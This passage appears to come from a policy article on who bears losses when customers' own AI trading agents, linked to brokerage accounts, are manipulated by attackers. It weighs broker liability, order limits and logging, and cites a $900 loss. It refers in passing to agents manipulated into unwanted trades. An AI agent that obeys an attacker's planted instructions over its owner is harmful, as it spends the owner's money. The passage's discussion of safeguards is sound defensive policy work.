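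elmerdata.ai makes a narrower and better argument. Atkins's principle works when a broker builds an agent and offers it to customers. But when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two, it isn't clear who deployed the tool. Until a regulator decides, brokers' terms of service will supply the answer in practice.

Existing law covers the attacker, the broker's own agents and the orders that any agent sends. The gap is therefore mostly in the treatment of customers' own agents. No US rule described here clearly requires anyone to check whether such an agent can resist manipulation, or to repay the customer when it can't.

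If brokers had to repay every loss caused by a compromised trading agent, owners would have less reason to keep approvals on. A customer could also blame an attacker for any bad trade, and the broker might find it hard to disprove the claim.

A more modest step would be to require brokers to offer enforced order limits and keep detailed logs. The letter to the SEC includes questions about both. A limit of $200 per stock would have cut the battery customer's loss from $900 to $100. Logs of what the agent read would help an arbitrator determine whether someone manipulated the agent or it simply made a bad trade, but the broker may not have those logs if the customer used an outside agent.
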